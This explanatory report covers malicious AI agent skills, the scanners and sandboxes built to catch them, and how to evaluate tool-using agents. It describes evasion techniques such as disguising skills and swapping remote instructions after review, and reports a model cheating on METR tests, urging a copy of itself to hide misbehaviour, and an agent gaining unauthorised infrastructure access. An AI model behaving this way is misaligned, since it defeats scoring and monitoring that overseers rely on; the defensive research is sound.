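An attacker can spread a harmful action over several files. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, give the example of a troubleshooting skill whose instructions, settings and script each look ordinary but together send away the user's credentials. Their scanner, MalSkills, first lists the sensitive operations in every file, such as reading a password or contacting a server. It then links operations that handle the same data, and uses both fixed rules and a language model to look for harmful chains. On 200 real skills it flagged 5% of the harmless ones and had an F1 score of 93%. F1 combines recall, the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches, with precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious:

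F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for companies that can't send private code to an outside model for checking. It uses small models that run locally. Ordinary software first collects the suspicious passages, so the model doesn't have to search a large package for them. The model then works out from `SKILL.md` what the skill should need to do, and judges whether the passages fit. In all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, this worked better than simply asking the same model for a verdict.

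The SkillLite scanner had an F1 of 90.5% on MalSkillBench and 96.6% on SkillTrustBench, but only 80.7% on a benchmark of real malicious skills whose behaviour researchers had confirmed. It took between 19 and 29 seconds per skill on the three benchmarks. It does not cover behaviour that appears only when a skill runs.

### Disguised skills

In July 2026, *Cloak and Detonate* tested whether scanners still recognise a malicious skill after software has changed its appearance but not its behaviour. The researchers were from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. They disguised 1,613 real malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub. For each scanner, they counted the skills that it had originally flagged but passed once they were disguised.

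The more effective of two disguises got at least 90% of these skills past every scanner. The other got more than 80% past most of the rule-based scanners. The evidence on model-based review is more limited, because the two scanners that rely on it were tested on a sample of only 100 skills.

The disguises also left skills useful. GPT-5.4 solved 52.6% of the tasks in SkillsBench with the original skills, and 53.5% and 55.5% with the two disguised versions, so a user would have no reason to suspect a disguised skill from the quality of its work.

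### Watching what a skill does

The same study proposes judging a skill by its behaviour. A skill can hide its code, but to steal a password it still has to read the password and send it somewhere. The researchers' tool, SkillDetonate, works as follows:

1. An agent uses the skill in a sandbox. If the skill creates new instructions while it runs, the agent receives those too.
2. When anything tries to open a sensitive file, the sandbox supplies a labelled marker instead of the real secret.
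3. Software outside the agent records file access, new processes and network connections, and follows the marked data from one to the next, even if a program encrypts it on the way.
4. The tool reports the skill if marked data goes to an unapproved address, if the skill writes outside its permitted folders, or if it runs a program from an untrusted source.

SkillDetonate caught 97% of attacks on a synthetic benchmark, averaged over the original skills and both disguised versions. It caught 87% of 622 real malicious skills. A Cisco scanner caught 98.6% of the same skills in their original form but only about 10% after either disguise. The paper labels this scanner static, but it used 5,600 tokens per skill, so it probably also called a language model.

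SkillDetonate raised false alarms on three of 150 harmless samples, a rate of 2%. A 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%, but this is too narrow because the samples were three versions each of 50 skills, not 150 independent skills. When the tool did not follow the marked data, the rate rose to 16% because it could no longer distinguish a skill that opens a sensitive file from one that steals it.

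The 87% detection rate excludes 81 real skills whose attacks the researchers could not reproduce in their sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all of them, its rate on the undisguised skills would be about 78%. Most of its actual misses occurred because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it. An agent running on a different model might follow it, so these skills could still harm users. Other attacks needed an account or server that the sandbox lacked.

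A skill can also try to detect that it is in a sandbox and hide its attack there, and a single test run will usually miss an attack that only a rare request triggers. SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes per skill, which is slower than the scanners. *Cloak and Detonate* therefore keeps static scanning as a fast first filter, but recommends against using it to decide whether a skill is safe.

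### How many flagged skills are malicious?

A detection rate of 97% does not mean that 97% of flagged skills are malicious. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and m the share of all skills that are malicious, then

share of flagged skills that are malicious = d × m / (d × m + f × (1 − m))

The table applies SkillDetonate's rates to 100,000 skills, assuming that either 0.16% are malicious (Liu and colleagues' estimate) or 11.9% are (Koi's first count on ClawHub).

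| | 0.16% malicious | 11.9% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 11,900 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 155 | 11,543 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,997 | 1,762 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | 7% | 87% |

Most of the same tool's warnings are therefore correct during a large campaign but false in a typical collection. At the detection and false-positive rates measured for Sentry in MalSkillBench, fewer than one in a hundred warnings would be correct if 0.16% of skills were malicious. Unless someone reviews the flagged skills, users will learn to ignore the warnings.

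These calculations assume that the rates are the same in the registry as in the test. The false-alarm rate affects the results most. Varying that rate within its 95% interval could put the 7% in the table anywhere from about 3% to 27%, whereas lowering the detection rate from 97% to 87% changes the 7% by less than one percentage point.

The MalSkills scanner had a much lower false-alarm rate on real registries than on its benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. They reviewed these by hand and judged 400 (65%) to be malicious and 220 harmless. At the benchmark rate of 5%, the scanner would have flagged about 7,500 harmless skills. The difference may be because the harmless skills in the benchmark were unusually hard to judge. The registries had not yet confirmed that the 400 were malicious, and nobody knows how many malicious skills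 the scanner missed.

### A skill that passed every scanner

The security company AIR tested the whole chain of checks in June 2026. It wrote a skill that helps users make a web page for their brand, and the maintainers of an open-source collection reviewed and accepted the skill. AIR then advertised it on Instagram. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, and Constantin reports that these included scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA.

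The skill's own files contained nothing malicious. They referred the agent to a documentation page that AIR controlled, and AIR changed that page after the skill had passed. The changed version only collected the user's e-mail address, but a real attacker could have used the page for something worse.

By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but the weakness would exist even if it had reached only a few hundred. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the skill's review on GitHub and found that the file was still online three months later.

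The scanners judged the files correctly, since the skill worked as described when they checked it. Pinning its files would not have helped, because AIR never had to change them. Even SkillDetonate would probably have found nothing before AIR changed the page. A review can establish only what a skill contained and did at the time, so it is of little use for a skill that takes instructions from elsewhere.

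Li and colleagues report that AIR scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, rely on at least one outside source of instructions that could change. Most of these are probably harmless. A user can check the outside page, save a copy and have the skill use that instead, but the copy will become outdated, and few people are likely to make the effort.

### Why a skill gets all of the agent's rights

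Protection while a skill runs starts from the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access it needs. This is fairly easy to apply to a tool. If the server behind `find_payments` has a read-only connection to the bank data, no call to that tool can move money, whatever input the model sends. The office manager can also disconnect the e-mail tool for a task that doesn't need it.

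Least privilege is harder to apply to a skill, because its instructions have no account or connection of their own. They are text in the context window, and the agent follows them using the same tools it uses for everything else. If the model calls a tool to upload a file, the harness can't easily trace that call to the user, a skill or a web page. A script bundled with a skill may run with all the permissions of the user who started the agent.

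A user who installs a skill approves its description but lets the skill do anything the agent can do, in this session and all later ones. Li and colleagues call this difference the consent gap. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated the gap in December 2025 with a skill advertised as a GIF maker. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware, which encrypted the user's files, while the agent received normal-looking output.

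The optional `allowed-tools` list in a skill's header does little to close this gap, because the specification does not say what a harness must do with it. An attacker can also list many tools, so the list limits a malicious skill only if the user or the harness checks it against the task. ChatGPT plugins were stricter in this respect, because they could carry out only the operations listed in their manifests.

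### Limits on files and network access

A sandbox can limit the damage from a malicious skill without detecting that the skill is malicious. For the invoice task, it could let the agent read the invoice folder and the bank export, write one report, and connect only to the model's own service. If a skill told the agent to back up the invoices to a stranger's server, the upload would fail even if every scanner had passed the skill and the model obeyed. The same limits would have prevented much of the damage in Cato's demonstration, because the script could not have downloaded the ransomware or encrypted files elsewhere on the computer.

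But the sandbox can't check whether a permitted action is right. It would let the agent write a report that lists an unpaid invoice as paid. If the task requires e-mail, the agent could send stolen data in a message, unless further checks track where the data came from, as in CaMeL.

Tight limits also break some legitimate skills. A skill that edits documents may need access to many folders, and one that does research needs the web. Li and colleagues propose basing the limits on the access each skill's author declares, but the format doesn't require this declaration, so users have to find out what a skill needs by trial and error. Starting with little access and adding more when a task fails for lack of it is safer than starting with full access.

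Files with standing instructions need extra protection. Many agents read a file such as `AGENTS.md` at the start of every session, so a skill that changes it can influence later sessions that don't use the skill. A harness can make such files read-only while the agent works and require the user's approval for any change.

Logs are a weaker safeguard, because they may not record harmful actions. In February 2026 the security company Mitiga published a test skill that sent a developer's entire codebase to an outside server. The skill needed four interactions with the user, and the audit log stayed empty. Even a complete log would help only if someone knew which files and addresses the skill was supposed to use.

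### Asking the user

A person can notice problems that a sandbox can't detect, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. But an approval prompt is only as useful as the information it contains, and the manager can't tell from a request to run `match.py` what the script will do.

Prompts also take up the user's attention. Suppose the agent asks for permission before each of 200 payment searches. At five seconds per decision, the manager spends nearly 17 minutes approving harmless requests and could easily miss a harmful one. The manager may well start approving requests without reading them, or choose to allow all further requests. Prompts are better kept for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying a bill or writing to a new address, while the sandbox handles routine cases.

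A permission prompt also has to appear before the action it covers. In February 2026 Check Point disclosed a flaw in Claude Code that let a project folder's settings run commands before the user was asked whether to trust the project. Answering every prompt correctly would not have protected the user. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

### What registries and harnesses require by default

ClawHub requires publishers' accounts to be at least one week old. It also relies on VirusTotal and its own scanner, as Wang and colleagues describe. The registry skills.sh also uses outside scanners, according to VPNCentral's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh*. Neither registry verifies publishers' identities. Li and colleagues write that the major marketplaces do not require a security review before publication, so a skill can be listed without anyone having read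 it.

The skill specification does not require a harness to isolate skills, enforce `allowed-tools` or ask the user again when a skill changes. Anthropic's products differ on the first two points. Skills run in a sandbox on the Claude API, but in Claude Code they run on the user's computer with the user's permissions, unless the user turns on its separate file and network limits. Claude Code uses `allowed-tools` when authorising tool calls, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores the field. An office that moves its invoice skill from Claude Code to an agent built with the SDK must therefore set the tool limits again in the new agent.

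## How should one test what an agent can do with tools and skills?

A test of an agent measures the combination of the model, the harness, the tools, the skills and the budget of time, tokens or money, and changing any of these can change the score. A good test therefore specifies all five and varies them deliberately. It also prevents the agent from accessing the scorer or real systems.

### One model in two harnesses

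Li and colleagues ran three models on SkillsBench, each in both OpenHands and its developer's own harness. The table shows the pass rates, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Model | Harness | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 |
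| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |

Opus 4.7 does about equally well in OpenHands and Claude Code without skills, but with skills it does 8.1 points better in Claude Code. An evaluator who changed only one thing at a time would miss this. Starting from OpenHands without skills, switching to Claude Code adds 0.9 points and providing skills adds 11.1. If those gains simply added up, doing both would give about 54.1%, but the measured rate is 61.2%.

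Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how each harness finds skills, prompts the model and runs its actions. They report that in some harnesses, agents acknowledge a skill's content and then don't use it. But a model doesn't always do better in its developer's own harness. With skills, GPT-5.5 reaches nearly the same pass rate in both harnesses. Its gain is larger in Codex only because its pass rate without skills is lower there.

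The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. With skills, GLM 5.1 solves 58.4% of the tasks in OpenHands, which is more than Opus 4.7 solves in the same harness but less than Opus 4.7 solves in Claude Code.

### What the harness lets a model remember

The gap between harnesses was much larger when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

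| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (thousand $) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand $) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings. The Provider Adapter leads by 35.9 points when both run at maximum effort and by 45.1 points when both run at high effort. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scores 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

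OpenAI had already described the cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives only the combined score for the two changes, so their separate contributions are unknown.

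OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because its own products use them. The company has an interest in settings that raise its scores, but its argument is sound if the goal is to learn what its customers' agents can do. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same interface, and now reports both scores with labels.

Without the labels, readers can easily compare the wrong figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

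ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code in a sandbox. In one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

Some changes of testing software matter less. In January 2026, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, replaced its task suite and its evaluation infrastructure. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for a version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, but METR (2026) attributes only a relatively small share of the changes to the infrastructure.

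### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the best performance an agent is capable of. If an agent solves a task honestly, it has the ability. If it fails, a different harness, tool or skill might still have let it succeed. An evaluator can test only a few configurations, so

best score among the configurations tested ≤ best score among all possible configurations

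In one SkillsBench task on detecting intrusions, 18 combinations of model and harness made 54 attempts without skills, and all of them failed. With a skill available, 81.5% of attempts passed. For zero successes in 54 similar attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 5.4%, which was reasonable for agents without the skill but did not apply to agents that had it.

Underestimating an agent matters most when the ability is dangerous. An office may miss a chance to save some work if a test underestimates how well an agent reconciles invoices. But if the test underestimates how well the agent can attack a computer network, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Somebody may later publish the skill or tool that the agent lacked, and the developer can't test a skill before anyone has written it.

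Skills can also help a weaker model outperform a stronger one. MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9% of SkillsBench tasks with skills, while GLM 5.1 solved 32.7% without them in the same harness. A developer who judges a model safe because it scores below an earlier, stronger model should therefore check whether both had access to the same skills. The average gain of 16.6 points is too small to use as a safety margin, since gains on some tasks exceed 80 points.

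This argument has a limit, because someone has to know the missing procedure to write it down. If a skill contains every step of an attack, its author could probably have carried out the attack without the model. Ignoring this limit would mean that no test could ever justify releasing a model. A more useful test gives the agent the best tools and skills that a realistic attacker could obtain or write, then measures how much the model adds.

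### When has an evaluator tried hard enough?

METR combines several kinds of evidence to judge whether its tests have missed something. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

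For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received more help from OpenAI:

- a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual safeguards, so that a refusal would not look like an inability
- the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal whether it misunderstood a task, could not do it or chose not to
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness

METR also compared its findings with benchmark scores from OpenAI and with the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, although it considered its main measurement unreliable.

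METR used a different argument for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had found that small further improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks, and it then judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do. A new tool can change them without changing the model, so this type of argument needs rechecking when users connect the model to something its evaluators never considered.

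A developer can also improve the configuration in rounds, for instance with better prompts, a larger budget and a skill written by an expert, and measure each version on tasks not used for tuning. If several rounds bring no further gain, more of the same effort probably won't help, but a different change might. Astra scored at most 62.7% in the Standard harness, however much it reasoned, but nearly 100% once the harness preserved its reasoning.

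Outside evaluators depend on developers for much of this access. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions in response, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But access alone doesn't let others check the findings. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of its research, and the company then redacted the most important evidence from their report as proprietary.

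### A test plan for the invoice agent

Suppose the office manager wants to know whether the invoice skill is worth using, and whether it is safe. A test could go as follows:

1. Write down the configuration: the versions of the model and harness, every tool definition, a hash of each skill file, the agent's permissions, and the limits on time and tokens.
2. Divide the tasks. The skill's author may use the invoices from January to March, and the evaluator scores the agent on those from April to June. Otherwise the test may reward a skill that fits only the months its author saw.
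3. Run the agent with and without the skill, then change the harness, the tools, the model and the budget one at a time.
4. Test combinations of the components that mattered, since their effects may not simply add up.
5. Replace the skill with an irrelevant one of equal length, such as instructions for booking business trips.
6. Repeat every run several times and compare the results task by task.
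7. Attack the same configuration, and measure both the attacks that succeed and the invoices the agent still handles correctly.
8. Repeat a small part of the test whenever a component changes.

Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. Two versions of each of the five components give 2⁵ = 32 configurations. On 87 tasks with three trials each, that is 8,352 runs, or roughly $53,000 to $92,000 at the $6.37 to $10.99 per run that Opus 4.7 cost in OpenHands. Testing a baseline and five variants that each change one component takes only 1,566 runs. The evaluator can then spend the remaining budget on the most likely interactions, such as the one between skill and harness.

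The irrelevant skill in step 5 shows whether extra text alone changes the agent's behaviour. An agent that sees a description about business trips will probably never open the file, so for this comparison the harness should load both the real skill and the irrelevant one in full. A second control, which Li and colleagues also propose, supplies only reference documentation, such as a plain note that foreign payments may arrive 15 euros short.

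Evaluators should report cost alongside the pass rate because a skill may raise both. Ding and colleagues found that skill benchmarks mostly report whether the agent passed or failed, and overlook token cost, delay and the type of error. Evaluators should also count every run they started, including those that ran out of time. SkillsBench uses a timed-out run only if no completed run is available to replace it. That is reasonable when a server fails, but it could overstate the performance of a configuration that is often too slow.

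Step 7 uses the same configuration because usefulness and security both depend on it. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solves 61.2% of SkillsBench tasks with skills, and in Ning and colleagues' tests the same model and harness carried out 27.4% of the attacks meant to cause immediate harm. The two figures come from different skills, tasks and permissions, so they don't describe the same agent. For the invoice agent, the evaluator could add a harmful backup step to a copy of the skill and rerun the same months. If a stricter sandbox blocks the upload, the evaluator should repeat the runs without an attack, in case the sandbox also stops the agent from reading the bank export.

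### How uncertain is a measured gain?

A gain on SkillsBench is an average over 87 tasks, with three trials per task in each condition. For conclusions about similar tasks in general, its 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the gains from task to task. Suppose s is 40 points. A set of skills that turned one task in five from certain failure into certain success, and changed nothing else, would produce exactly this spread. The margin is then 1.96 × 40 / √87 = 8.4 points. The gain for Opus 4.7 would lie between 9.8 and 26.6 points in Claude Code, and between 2.7 and 19.5 in OpenHands.

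Both intervals are above zero, so skills probably help in both harnesses. It is less certain that they help more in Claude Code. The difference between the two gains is 7.1 points, and if it also varied by 40 points from task to task, its interval would run from −1.3 to 15.5. We would need about 250 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.1 points. All three models that Li and colleagues tested in two harnesses gained more in their developer's own harness. This makes a real effect more likely, but the three comparisons use the same tasks and skills, so they are not independent.

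Running more trials per task helps only up to a point, because it averages out luck but not the differences between tasks. Suppose those differences have a standard deviation of 30 points and luck accounts for the rest of the variation. Unlimited trials on the same 87 tasks would reduce the margin of error from 8.4 to 6.3 points, while doubling the number of tasks, with three trials each, would reduce it to 5.9.

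Three trials are far too few to judge a skill on a single task. If an agent passes a task half the time and the skill has no effect, there is an 11% chance that the agent passes at least two more runs in three trials with the skill than in three without it. The skill would then appear to add at least 67 percentage points. An office that cares about one job should repeat that job many times instead of relying on a benchmark's result for a similar task.

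### Agents that exploit the scorer

An agent may cheat on a test with the same tools it needs to do the work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model used an intermediate submission to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

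The cheating made METR's main measurement almost meaningless. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR obtained three very different values for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
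| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it been unable to cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

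An agent that cheats by breaking into a scorer has not shown that it can write the requested software, but it has shown some ability to find and exploit weaknesses, which is the relevant result for some questions. Evaluators should therefore report cheating separately and show how the score changes when they count it differently. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

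An evaluator can make cheating harder by keeping the answers and the scoring program out of the agent's environment until the run ends. SkillsBench withholds its reference solutions and verifiers and builds a fresh container for each run, so one run can't leave anything behind for the next. For the invoice test, the correct list of unpaid invoices should be on a different computer from the agent. People or software should also read the record of each run, especially when an agent solves an unusually hard task.

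A low rate of detected cheating may mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents, and would worry about evasion if a future model showed far fewer of them. To reduce the pressure on models to evade monitoring, OpenAI does not train them against their chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. METR says that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

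### Tests that reach real systems

Testing hacking ability creates a further danger, because the agent needs the means to attack something. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on a breach of the company's infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during evaluations called ExploitGym. OpenAI lists the incident among its misalignment reports, as a case of using peers' work to gain unauthorised access to its research infrastructure. Each agent therefore needs its own sandbox, unless cooperation is part of the test, because agents isolated only as a group may still pass access or findings to one another.

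Evaluators need to give an agent powerful tools and generous permissions to elicit its capabilities well, but containing it requires strict limits. They can do both by giving the agent realistic copies of the systems it needs. The invoice agent can search an invented bank export and send e-mail through a server that delivers nothing. A hacking agent can attack a simulated company network with no route to the internet. Any passwords and access keys the agent could steal should work only inside the simulation.

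Before the test, the evaluator should try to reach an outside address from within the sandbox, since one wrong network setting can undo the isolation. Software outside the sandbox should record every connection and stop the run if the agent reaches an unapproved system. In the PRO-LONG tests, ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of its sandbox, but those tasks were puzzle games, and an agent whose task is to break into computers has more reason to test its sandbox for weaknesses.

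A simulation that lacks a service the agent would have used can make the agent look less capable than it is. DynamicMCPBench's recorded tool results have the same problem. If an agent fails because something was missing, the evaluator should add it to the simulation and rerun the task instead of connecting the agent to the real service.
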